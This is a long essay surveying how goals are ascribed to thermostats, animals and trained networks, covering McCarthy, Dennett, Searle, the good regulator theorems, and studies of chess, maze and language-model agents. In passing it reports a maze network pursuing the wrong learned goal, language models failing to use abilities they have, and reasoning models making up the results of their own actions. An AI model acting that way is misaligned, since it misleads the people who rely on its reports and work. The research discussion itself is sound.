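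Their objection about how specifically we state a goal is harder to answer. We can add a condition to almost any goal, and in many situations the longer version predicts the same behaviour as the shorter one. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only claim it for later. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time.

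The problem gets worse when another animal is involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out, before choosing where to go, whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling a goal from an error.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe how a system relates to an observer's framework. They think the measures still have some use, but want researchers to state their assumptions and apply the methods only in suitable cases.

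### Testing the remedies

Penalising complexity works well against goals that merely copy behaviour. Stating the goal "do exactly what this thermostat does" requires stating what the thermostat does, so the goal is no simpler than a mechanistic description. McCarthy's preference for economical ascriptions excludes such goals for the same reason. But a complexity penalty cannot reliably distinguish a person's goals from their errors. Including running time in the penalty doesn't help, because the planner that simply follows the policy runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate solution keeps one of the two trivially simple.

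Intervening on a system can distinguish goals that predict different responses. If we turn both thermostats' dials to 17 °C, the working one changes its output and the broken one doesn't. Moving the cheese shows whether the mouse wanted the corner. But no intervention can refute the zero reward, because every response is compatible with it. Interventions also can't distinguish two combinations of planner and reward that produce the same policy, since the policy already includes the response to every intervention. Suppose the man starts catching his train after a friend explains that he may lose his job. We would probably infer that he had wanted to catch it all along, but only because we assume that people make fewer mistakes when they know more.

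If we exclude goals that a system cannot affect, we remove the zero reward and the stone's goal of getting cheese. We also remove the rock's goals, provided that we don't treat its rolling as a choice. The broken thermostat's goal of 20 °C remains if we still count the settings it could produce before it broke as options, because it can then affect the temperature setting. The rule also allows the goal of behaving exactly as the system does, as long as the system could have behaved differently.

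Specifying what the observer wants to know helps most when the possible goals differ only in detail. If we want to know whether the mouse will eat bread, we have to distinguish wanting cheese from wanting food, which we can do by offering it bread. If we only want to know which way it will turn in a maze where the only food is cheese, either description will do. A coach may need to know whether a tennis player cares about her margin of victory, and can watch how she plays when she is far ahead. Knowing the question often settles the other commitments too. Someone who asks whether a man can find his way in the dark should include his stick as part of the system, while a doctor examining his arm should not.

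### Whether a frame is arbitrary

A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Speed depends on the frame of reference, but a claim about speed within a given frame can still be wrong. On the relative reading of Sutton, goals also depend on a frame. Once an observer has fixed the question, the boundary, the possible goals and the way the system makes mistakes, the system's behaviour can show that one goal predicts better than another.

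The comparison with speed is imperfect, because physicists have a rule for converting speeds from one frame to another, and nobody has such a rule for agency. An observer can also choose a frame badly. For example, including the goal of convincing people that a rock is a rock adds no predictions. When the question is what a system will do, the choice of frame is therefore not arbitrary, because we can judge a frame by how well it answers that question.

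An observer has to assume more to say what a system *really* wants. Two observers could agree about everything the man who misses his train would ever do, but disagree about whether sleeping in is a mistake. A friend who wants to help him has to assume which of his choices are mistakes. Most people might make the same assumption, and there may be good reasons for it, but no one can tell from his behaviour alone that it is right.

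## The gradation from thermostats to people

McCarthy and Sutton both allowed for degrees of intelligence, so a person should have more of some quality than a thermostat does. Complexity is a poor candidate for that quality. McCarthy remarked that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, even though they are more complex than thermostats. He thought the same might be true of a computer's basic hardware, considered without its programs.

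A car of the 1970s had thousands of parts, but they did not work together to bring about an outcome when conditions changed. If the driver let go of the wheel on a bend, the car left the road. A mechanistic description of such a car is long because the car is complex, and no short goal-based description can replace it. Cruise control adds little complexity, but it lets us predict the car's speed on a hill from the speed the driver has set.

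### Six ways to be further along

Systems differ in the range of disturbances they can handle and the variety of means they can use. A thermostat can respond to an open window, but only by running the furnace longer, whereas James's frog can look for another way around the glass. Systems also differ in how far ahead they pursue outcomes, how much they learn, whether they have beliefs about beliefs, and whether they can revise their goals.

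| | Thermostat | Frog | Chess program | Corporation | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | Gains and losses of heat | Obstacles, predators, some injuries | Any legal move by the opponent | Lost staff, new rivals, new laws | Very many, including unfamiliar ones |
| Means | Heat on or off | Swimming, jumping, hiding | Any legal move | Whatever it can hire or buy | Whatever they can do, make or ask for |
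| Looking ahead | None | Seconds or minutes | Many moves, within one game | Decades | Decades, and past their own death |
| Learning | None | Avoids prey that has stung it | None in some programs, a great deal in others | Through its records and staff | A great deal |
| Beliefs about beliefs | None | No clear sign | Assumes that the opponent will see good replies | Studies what its customers think | Many |
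| Revising goals | None | Switches between food, safety and mating | None | Can change its line of business | Can reject goals they grew up with |

We can safely rank one system above another if it is at least as high in every row and higher in at least one. By this rule, a person ranks above a thermostat. But the rule can't rank a frog against a chess program, because the program looks further ahead while the frog can handle many more kinds of disturbance. A corporation and a person have no clear order either. A corporation can build an airliner, and in 1993 Disney issued bonds that mature after a hundred years, but a person can change plans in a second.

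Such an arrangement is called a partial order because it ranks only some pairs. To get a single ranking, an observer has to decide how much each row counts, as Legg and Hutter did for environments by giving simple ones more weight. Depending on the weights, either the frog or the chess program could come first.

Most of these differences also make a goal-based description more useful, but the ability to revise goals makes it less useful. If a company that makes rubber boots starts making telephones, we can no longer use its old goal to predict what it will do, and we have to know what would lead it to adopt a new one.

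### Kinds of self-awareness

McCarthy divided the row about beliefs further. He expected self-consciousness to come in many kinds, and he described four levels:

1. The system can almost always observe or control certain facts about itself, such as the positions of its joints.
2. It has a term for itself, "I", and treats itself as a lasting object with a location, like other objects.
3. It regards itself as one actor among others, and the conditions that let it do something resemble those that let others do it.
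4. It applies words such as "believes", "wants" and "can" to itself. It also has beliefs about past situations and can imagine future ones.

McCarthy did not require the self to have a single body, since a computer could have its sensors and motors in several places. A thermostat does not reach the first level, because it senses the room rather than itself. A frog probably reaches it, since it has to control its legs to jump. McCarthy mentions in *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983) that an ape can recognize itself in a mirror and a monkey cannot, which might put the ape at the second level, while people reach all four.

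A computer program can examine itself more thoroughly than a person can, because its whole memory is open to inspection. McCarthy noted that operating systems often calculate a number from their own code every few minutes and compare it with the expected value, to check that no fault has altered the code. But such a system may still have no term for itself, and McCarthy said that programmers didn't yet know how to make a program look at itself in a useful way. Access to one's own state therefore has to be counted separately from an understanding of oneself as an actor.

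### Elaborating the thermostat

In the same notes, McCarthy planned to make the thermostat more complex until it was hard to describe what people know about it without using mental terms. His examples were a thermostat, a "fancy thermostat" and an operating system. He started with the thermostat because people can also understand it physically. He thought the intentional stance was most useful when nothing else could express what we know, but that it would always seem mysterious if we studied only those cases.

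In his notes, McCarthy also explains when it is informative to say that a machine wants something. If a computer beeps for more paper only when its printer is empty, saying that it wants more paper adds nothing to saying that the printer is empty. But a more elaborate computer might ask early because it expects a long print job, because the competent operator is about to go off duty, or because it mistakenly believes that the paper is running out. In each case, a user who doesn't know all these conditions can still correctly say that the computer wants more paper.

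In *True Believers*, Dennett imagined a more elaborate thermostat to answer a different question, namely what a thermostat's beliefs are about. Nothing inside a simple thermostat has much to do with heat. The same switch, connected to a float and a tap, could regulate the water level in a tank, and its belief "too cold" would become "too low".

He imagined giving the thermostat more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can recognize people huddling and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing around the doors. Nobody could use this device to control a water tank without rebuilding most of it. As it gains connections, fewer interpretations fit its internal states, until it is practically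 impossible to say they are about anything except the room's temperature.

Dennett thought there was no exact point at which the device would start to have real beliefs about the room. His view resembles McCarthy's comparison with cryptograms, in which a longer message has fewer sensible solutions. But Dennett's device advances along only some of the rows in the table. It has many more means and plans months ahead when it buys fuel, but its only goal is still to keep the room at the right temperature.

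### Rewiring, resetting, training and arguing

The biologist Michael Levin, in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), ordered systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. Someone has to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does, but can change what a thermostat does by turning its dial. A dog learns new behaviour from rewards and punishments, and a person can change their behaviour when given a good reason.

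At each step along this scale, a person can control the system with less knowledge of its mechanism. A clockmaker has to understand gears, while a dog trainer only has to know what the dog likes and when to give it. Someone who persuades a friend to take an umbrella doesn't need to know anything about the brain. This fits Sutton's view that understanding a system includes being able to control it.

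One system can respond to several of these methods. A surgeon can operate on a person's brain, paracetamol can lower the temperature a feverish body tries to maintain, and the same person also responds to training and arguments. Levin and his colleagues briefly disturbed the electrical signals between a flatworm's cells while it was regrowing after a cut, and some worms grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut the two-headed worms again in plain water, the worms grew two heads again, although their DNA had not changed. Levin interprets this as resetting the shape the cells aim for. Experimenters can also train flatworms, so the same animal can be like a thermostat in how it grows and a little like a dog in how it moves.

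Levin treats a system's place on the scale as something to find out by experiment. If a trainer changes an animal's behaviour with food, training works on that animal. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the animal may be untrainable or the trainer may have chosen a food that it doesn't like.

### What wider goals require inside

A system with one goal and one means of achieving it needs only a switch. Researchers have long argued about whether a system that pursues a wider range of goals needs a model of the world. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it regulates.

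In their setup, the outcome depends on the state of the system and on what the regulator does, and a good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a controller keeps a room at 20 °C by heating it in cold weather, doing nothing in mild weather and cooling it in hot weather. Its actions correspond one to one with the three kinds of weather, so in some sense it models the weather.

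Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less than their title suggests. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, the regulator must always respond to the same state in the same way. It could respond to every state in the same way. If a deep cellar stays at 12 °C in any weather, the best and simplest controller always does nothing, and this would count as a model of the weather. *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* also reports that the mathematician John Baez doubts that Conant and Ashby proved what they set out to prove.

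Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model. They replaced the old theorem with one showing that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having and updating beliefs about its surroundings, although those beliefs may be trivial. This result is more defensible, but it doesn't tell us when an agent has to know anything substantial.

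Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can achieve many different goals. A goal can be a single outcome, a sequence of outcomes to reach in order, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent does well enough at long sequences, someone who knows only which actions it chooses for each goal can work out how the environment behaves. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the environment completely, that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's results never change.

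In the proof, we do this by giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot knows how often a sticky button opens a door, and we don't. We ask it to press the button 100 times and let it choose in advance whether to aim for at most k openings or more than k. As k increases, a competent robot switches from choosing "more than k" to choosing "at most k". If it switches at about k = 70, we can infer that the button opens the door about 70% of the time.

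Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, n the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and δ the agent's greatest shortfall compared with the best possible agent. The estimate P̂ that we can extract from its choices then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, sequences of 51 sub-goals guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of the truth, and sequences of 5,001 guarantee one within 0.01. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, it takes sequences of 101 sub-goals to guarantee an estimate within 0.1. So even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. It can still be badly wrong about rare events, because a small error can be large relative to a tiny probability.

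Richens and colleagues also proved that agents need no such model if they pursue only outcomes that come immediately after their next action. Suppose an agent has one chance to open a door by pulling either the left or the right lever. The left lever is the better choice whether it works 90% of the time and the right works 80%, or it works 2% of the time and the right works 1%, so the agent can choose correctly without knowing either probability. This explains how a thermostat can manage without a model, since it only has to turn on the heat when the room is cold and doesn't have to know how long the room will take to warm up.

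The theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. A giant look-up table that gave the right action for every goal would encode one too. The theorem also doesn't cover every system that looks ahead, since a controller that prepares for cold evenings may have only one goal. But because it requires the agent to actually succeed at its goals, the theorem is more informative than showing that behaviour fits some imagined combination of beliefs and goals. As Richens and colleagues point out, an observer can attribute a world model even to an agent that acts at random.

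They tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from random movements through it, and with more experience they could handle longer sequences. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error. That error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the sequences the agents could handle.

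*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that an agent can only partly observe. An agent that chooses at random must still encode a model, although the guarantee is weaker and requires the agent to succeed more than half as often as the best possible one. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

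Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Combining the results, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, if two dials always move together, an agent can use them without knowing which one drives the other, until somebody disconnects them. The range of disturbances a system can handle and the range of goals it can pursue should therefore count separately.

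### Whether a thermostat's goals are its own

Some philosophers object that adding to a thermostat in this way never gives it real beliefs or goals. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and that a piece of metal on the wall is not even a candidate for having them. He thought we speak as if tools had knowledge because we use them for our own purposes. He added that if having a mind depended on the observer, anyone could decide that people lack minds and hurricanes have them.

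The hurricane is a poor objection to McCarthy, because under his criteria an observer can be wrong to ascribe beliefs, and ascribing them to a hurricane predicts its path no better than wind and temperature do. Searle's argument about enrichment is harder to answer. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but produces sensible Chinese replies by following rules for manipulating the characters. If we connect the room to a camera and motors, the man only receives and sends more characters, and he still doesn't understand any of them. Searle would therefore say that adding an eye and an ear to Dennett's thermostat only gives it more signals.

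McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, replied that Searle had confused the man with the process he carries out. A computer executes only its own machine language, but a program running on it may execute programs in a different language. Likewise, the process could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. This shows that Searle can't infer from the man's ignorance that nothing in the room understands Chinese, though it doesn't establish that the process does.

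The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a more specific account of what a thermostat lacks. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he observed that the bend of a thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature, but the strip controls the furnace because an engineer who knew this connected them. A frog that snaps at a bee and gets stung may learn to leave bees alone. Some state of its brain indicated that a bee was there, and learning made that state cause the frog to hold back. The state now controls the frog's behaviour because of what it indicated, without an engineer's help. Dretske thought that this was how an internal state's meaning comes to explain behaviour.

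Dretske's account does not separate animals from machines. He excluded inherited behaviour because natural selection explains why creatures with that behaviour exist, rather than why a particular one behaves as it does. Much of what a frog does would then be grouped with what a thermostat does. A controller that learns how a house loses heat might be excluded from that group, although an engineer still decided what counts as success for it.

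Biological accounts draw the line elsewhere. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) argues that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state, but for different reasons. People chose the thermostat's sensor, switch and setting. A cell's contents make and repair the membrane that holds them together, and if this stops, the cell falls apart. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for the cell whether or not anyone is watching.

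López-Díaz and Gershenson emphasize time because the parts of a living thing act, decay and need replacing at different rates. It has to act now in ways that keep it going later. They separate four conditions:

- **Autonomy:** the system makes and maintains the parts that keep it in existence.
- **Goal-directedness:** it tends towards states in which it can survive.
- **Agency:** it uses its own internal organization to adjust its dealings with its surroundings before a future state arrives.
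- **Open-endedness:** it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

They propose testing the first by damaging a part and seeing whether the system's own processes restore or replace it. To test for agency, an experimenter would disturb the internal states that seem to anticipate the future and check whether this impairs the system's preparation for it more than equally severe damage elsewhere does. They offer these tests and several numerical measures as a research programme, but give no results showing how well the tests and measures work.

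López-Díaz and Gershenson arrange their conditions in a partial order, with many cases between living things and machines rather than a single break. Researchers have made chemical bubbles that grow and reproduce without being cells. Viruses evolve but cannot rebuild themselves outside a host. Biologists build xenobots from living frog cells, which maintain themselves, in shapes that people choose. López-Díaz and Gershenson think current AI systems lack goals grounded in their own survival, but they allow that a non-living system could have such goals if it maintained itself in the right way.

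A more serious difficulty is that living things often pursue goals that destroy them. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. A hunger striker may starve for a political cause. Natural selection can explain the salmon's behavior, because its ancestors left offspring by doing the same, but then the salmon's goal depends on its ancestors' history, which is outside the salmon.

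Dennett argued in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) that human purposes depend on such a history too. He imagined someone who builds a robot to protect the capsule in which they will lie frozen until the twenty-fifth century. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and bargain with other robots for centuries without help. Its goals all derive from its maker's wish to survive, although it may make plans its maker never considered. Biologists similarly describe animals as bodies that natural selection has built to preserve genes. Dennett concluded that if goals with such an origin are not real, people don't have real goals either.

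Searle's defenders can reply that the robot's maker wanted something but natural selection never did, so people could not have derived their purposes from anyone. Dennett accepted that selection has no mind, but thought it could still favour a trait for a reason nobody had ever considered. That explains how a frog can have purposes without a designer, but it also lets a critic say that the frog's purposes are its own.

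Dennett's argument gives better support for the claim that the robot has its own goals than for the claim that people's goals are borrowed. It suggests that where a goal came from doesn't determine whether a system has it now. People who use contraception pursue goals that conflict with the ones natural selection favoured, and the robot might abandon its maker to save itself. A thermostat can't adopt a goal of its own in this way, because it can only do what its owner set it to do or fail to do it.

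By Sutton's test, where a goal came from matters only if knowing it helps someone predict or control the system. Sometimes it does help. We can expect a frog's scratched skin to heal, but a thermostat can't repair a scratched strip. We could add a row for self-repair to the table, where the thermostat and the chess program would both score zero. Searle would still object that a system could do well in every row without having a mind, and no prediction about its behaviour would prove him wrong.

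### Consciousness and moral standing

Searle's objection is one reason not to infer consciousness from a system's place on the scale. McCarthy's levels of self-awareness don't settle whether a system is conscious either, because he defined awareness as believing certain sentences and did not discuss what it feels like to believe them. López-Díaz and Gershenson also set aside whether a slime mould, a single cell that moves and finds food without a nervous system, has a mind. They ask whether its internal rhythms guide its future actions.

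McCarthy treated morality as separate from intelligence. He thought people would need two things to judge a machine's actions morally. The first was a theory that could ascribe to the machine beliefs such as "the action would harm someone", along with beliefs about the welfare of others and perhaps its own. The second was at least one moral principle that is not just a statement of physical fact. No machine of his day had such beliefs, and he thought a machine might reach any level of problem-solving ability without them.

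He also doubted that people should ever build machines that could deserve moral blame or have rights, even if they learned how. In his 1983 notes, he asked what a program would need in order to have rights or obligations, and observed that a computer isn't hungry for electricity the way a person can be hungry for food. He added that "we don't want Asimov's third law", the rule in Isaac Asimov's stories that a robot must protect its own existence.

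## Goal-based and mechanistic descriptions of trained neural networks

In Sutton's chess example, the programmer beats the program because he wrote it and knows how it chooses a move. Nobody has that advantage over a program that was trained to play. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies and adds them using stored values called weights. Engineers choose the layers and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights by repeatedly making small adjustments that improve the results.

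The engineers can still print every weight and predict the network's next move by running a copy, but that doesn't give them a description anyone can use in their head. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, has a network with about 109 million weights. Computing one move requires several billion multiplications, which would take a person more than a century at one per second.

The programmer of McCarthy's time-sharing system designed it around features such as quotas and could look them up in the code. Nobody wrote "count the pieces" into Leela's weights, so anyone who wants a short mechanistic description of Leela has to find one by experiment. Rajcic and Søgaard call the weights of language models "unfathomable to the engineer".

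The engineers know which outcome the training favoured. Leela's network suggests moves to a search procedure, and training makes the network more likely to suggest the moves that the search explored most. A reasonable first prediction is therefore that Leela will play the move that wins.

### A chess network that finds the win and plays something else

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested Leela's network without its search procedure on 10,000 chess puzzles, each with one clearly best line of play. The network solved 88.6% of them. An observer who could find the best line in each puzzle and predicted that the network would play it would have been right almost nine times in ten.

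Jenner, Kapur and colleagues had already looked for the mechanism in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could replace the numbers for one square with those from a slightly different position and see whether the network's choice of move changed. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply. In one layer, replacing that square's numbers weakened the correct move by an amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They also trained a probe, a small program that reads a fact from a network's internal numbers, and it identified this later move with 92% accuracy.

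Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that a chess network looks ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. The network also seemed to consider more than one line. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often chose the other. The results varied greatly with the type of position.

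These studies suggest a short mechanistic description: the network looks a few moves ahead and plays the move that turns out best. Sandmann and colleagues found cases where this description fails. They passed each layer's result straight to the output stage to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at an intermediate layer but then played a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

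The network still looked ahead on the puzzles it failed. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, a probe could identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved. In 97% of the failed puzzles, the network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose.

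In 87.3% of the failures, the winning line involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's last few layers shifted it towards safer moves. To test whether this shift caused the failures, they altered the internal numbers near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. On the general set of 10,000, the altered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

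So "it wants to win" and "it plays what its look-ahead finds" both predict the wrong move in these puzzles. We could add a false belief that the sacrifice will lose to the goal-based description, but the network's own estimate of the result contradicts that in nearly every case. Adding a second goal of staying safe works better, because it predicts the direction of the mistakes. We still can't use it to predict which puzzles the network will fail, since about a quarter of the puzzles the network solved in the general set also involved a sacrifice.

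The mechanistic description needs a similar correction and has a similar gap. Sandmann and colleagues cannot precisely explain how the last layers override the look-ahead, so an observer still has to run the network to find out whether they will. Yet removing even the last of these layers makes the network much weaker. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the complete network had a rating of 2268 and the version without the last layer had 1670, a difference at which the stronger player can expect about 97% of the points.

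The result also depends on whether we count the network or the whole engine as the player. Given enough time, Leela's search procedure finds the winning move in most of the puzzles that the network fails to solve on its own. "It wants to win" therefore predicts the engine's moves better than the network's.

### A maze network with two possible goals

A network's behavior during training also may not show which goal it has learned. Researchers trained a network to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese in or near the top right corner. The descriptions "it goes to the cheese" and "it goes to the corner" therefore predicted almost the same paths during training. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the network often ignored it and went to the corner.

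*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified several groups of numbers inside this network that tracked the cheese's position. To tell whether the network was pursuing the cheese, we also need to know how it used this information, because a system can track where something is without going there.

### Separating unwillingness from inability

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. If a person gives it a task and it does badly, it may lack the ability or it may have failed to use an ability that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

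GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if its abilities are poor. A model that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are inaccurate. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, while the average of sixteen is off by about 0.2. A model whose goal is to build the tallest tower should therefore measure the blocks repeatedly.

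To estimate what a model could do, the researchers first asked it only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size for every block and always stacks the two that seem tallest. With four blocks, choosing two at random gives an average tower of 15 centimetres, and choosing perfectly gives 17. If, to use invented figures, the simulated builder averages 16.8 centimetres and the model 16.2, the model gains 1.2 centimetres over random choice and the builder gains 1.8, so the model scores 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. The model falls 0.8 centimetres short of a perfect tower, and only 0.2 of that comes from measurement errors.

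The other tasks were harder:

- The model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- It also has to build the towers, while random actions sometimes replace its own and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupt it.
- It has to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each version. Most models fell short of a full score on some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements,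 and then continued without taking them.

The scores did not simply follow ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, yet did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test in which a tower fell down and the model could rebuild it or give up. These similar rankings give some support to treating goal-directedness as a lasting property of a model.

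Longer conversations can make language models less accurate, which might have explained the results. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task, so length was not the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

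It is less certain whether the unused ability amounts to unwillingness. Knowing when to measure carefully is an ability too, and a model might lack it. The researchers found from the records that the models nearly always had the right general approach, but had to add a hint to three of the tasks before all the models took into account that their first arrangement might not be the best. A model may also be pursuing another goal. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking sixteen measurements. A low score therefore shows that a model pursued the goal in the instructions weakly, but it could still be pursuing another goal strongly.

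Newer models have replaced all eight, and the tests excluded models that reason at length before answering because these models often made up the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, though the method could still work on them.

### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* builds on this work without repeating the block experiments. It examines whether a model that makes a wrong move has a mistaken picture of its surroundings. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

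The model played in much the same way when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, as we would expect if it was heading for the goal. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. The description "it wants to reach the goal square" predicts most of the model's moves, but not its detours to the useless key.

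They then used a probe to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and usually placed the goal and the model's position close to where they really were. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. For these moves, we can still say that the model has the goal if we add that it has a false belief, as McCarthy did for the thermostat with a candle beside it.

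This explanation is weaker than the percentage makes it seem. There are only four directions, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on an inaccurate map by luck. The reconstructed map also predicted the model's moves slightly worse than the real one did. About 82% of all moves were right on the reconstructed map, compared with 87% on the real one. When the researchers altered the activations in single layers at the places where the probe had read the map, the model's moves did not change. The probe may have found information that the model holds but does not use in that form.

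### Detecting goals in activations

The probes in these studies looked for facts, such as where a piece will land. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness itself. They start with two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and finds a policy that does well by it. If both ways are equally likely to begin with, and a classifier estimates a probability p that a given policy came from a reward function, the policy's goal-directedness is

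G = p / (1 − p).

A policy with p = 0.8 scores 4. They also compare ordinary reward functions with sparse ones, which give rewards in only a few situations. A policy usually has to look further ahead to score well on a sparse reward function.

In simulated worlds with ten states, a classifier could often distinguish policies that served a reward function from random policies. One useful clue was that random policies more often stayed in the same state forever.

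For language models, Xu and Rivera needed a substitute for sparse rewards. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on solutions to mathematics problems, scoring some copies on every piece of text in a solution, some on ten randomly chosen pieces, and some on only one. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations. On copies trained with a different set of problems, the classifier still ranked those scored on one piece as the most sparsely trained, followed by those scored on ten and then those scored on every piece.

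The classifier therefore detected something about how the models had been trained, but probably not goal-directedness. All the copies learned to continue the same kind of text, and scoring a model on fewer pieces doesn't require it to look further ahead. One of Xu and Rivera's checks also failed. In a simulated taxi game, they changed 70 to 80 of a policy's choices so that the taxi got stuck driving in loops, but their classifier rated the policy about as goal-directed as before. They describe their tests in that game as inconclusive.

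Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. Two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, so what a classifier learns from one may not apply to the other. A goal can also depend on things outside the system. A mouse may find cheese by searching for anything yellow, in which case nothing in its brain corresponds specifically to cheese.

To support the first objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used a classifier to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

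The experiment shows less than that. The weights must contain the answer, because anyone could run a network on examples of both tasks and see which it gets right. The classifier failed to extract it, but Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this might be a limitation of the classifier. It also used weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations. The objection about the mouse is harder to answer. Even a perfect reading of its brain would show only that it searches for yellow things. To predict that it will end up with cheese, we would also have to look at what is yellow in its surroundings.

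### Three descriptions of language models

People who agree on all these results can still disagree about how to describe a language model. Someone who follows Dennett would credit it with beliefs and goals if doing so predicts its behavior. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is better understood as playing a character, so the goals belong to the character and change with it. Others think it is enough to call the model a next-word predictor, which continues a text the way similar texts usually continue.

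The three descriptions predict the same behavior in most ordinary conversations, but in their simplest forms they predict different results for three tests. Shanahan and colleagues suggested one of these tests, which uses the game of twenty questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person plays the game with a chatbot up to the last answer, then has the chatbot regenerate that answer repeatedly.

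| Test | It has beliefs and goals | It plays a character | It predicts the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last answer in twenty questions | It names the same object each time | It names various objects that all fit its earlier answers | It names objects common in such games, including some that don't fit |
| Give it a new role but the same task | It pursues much the same goals | It pursues the new character's goals | It changes whatever usually differs in texts about such a role |
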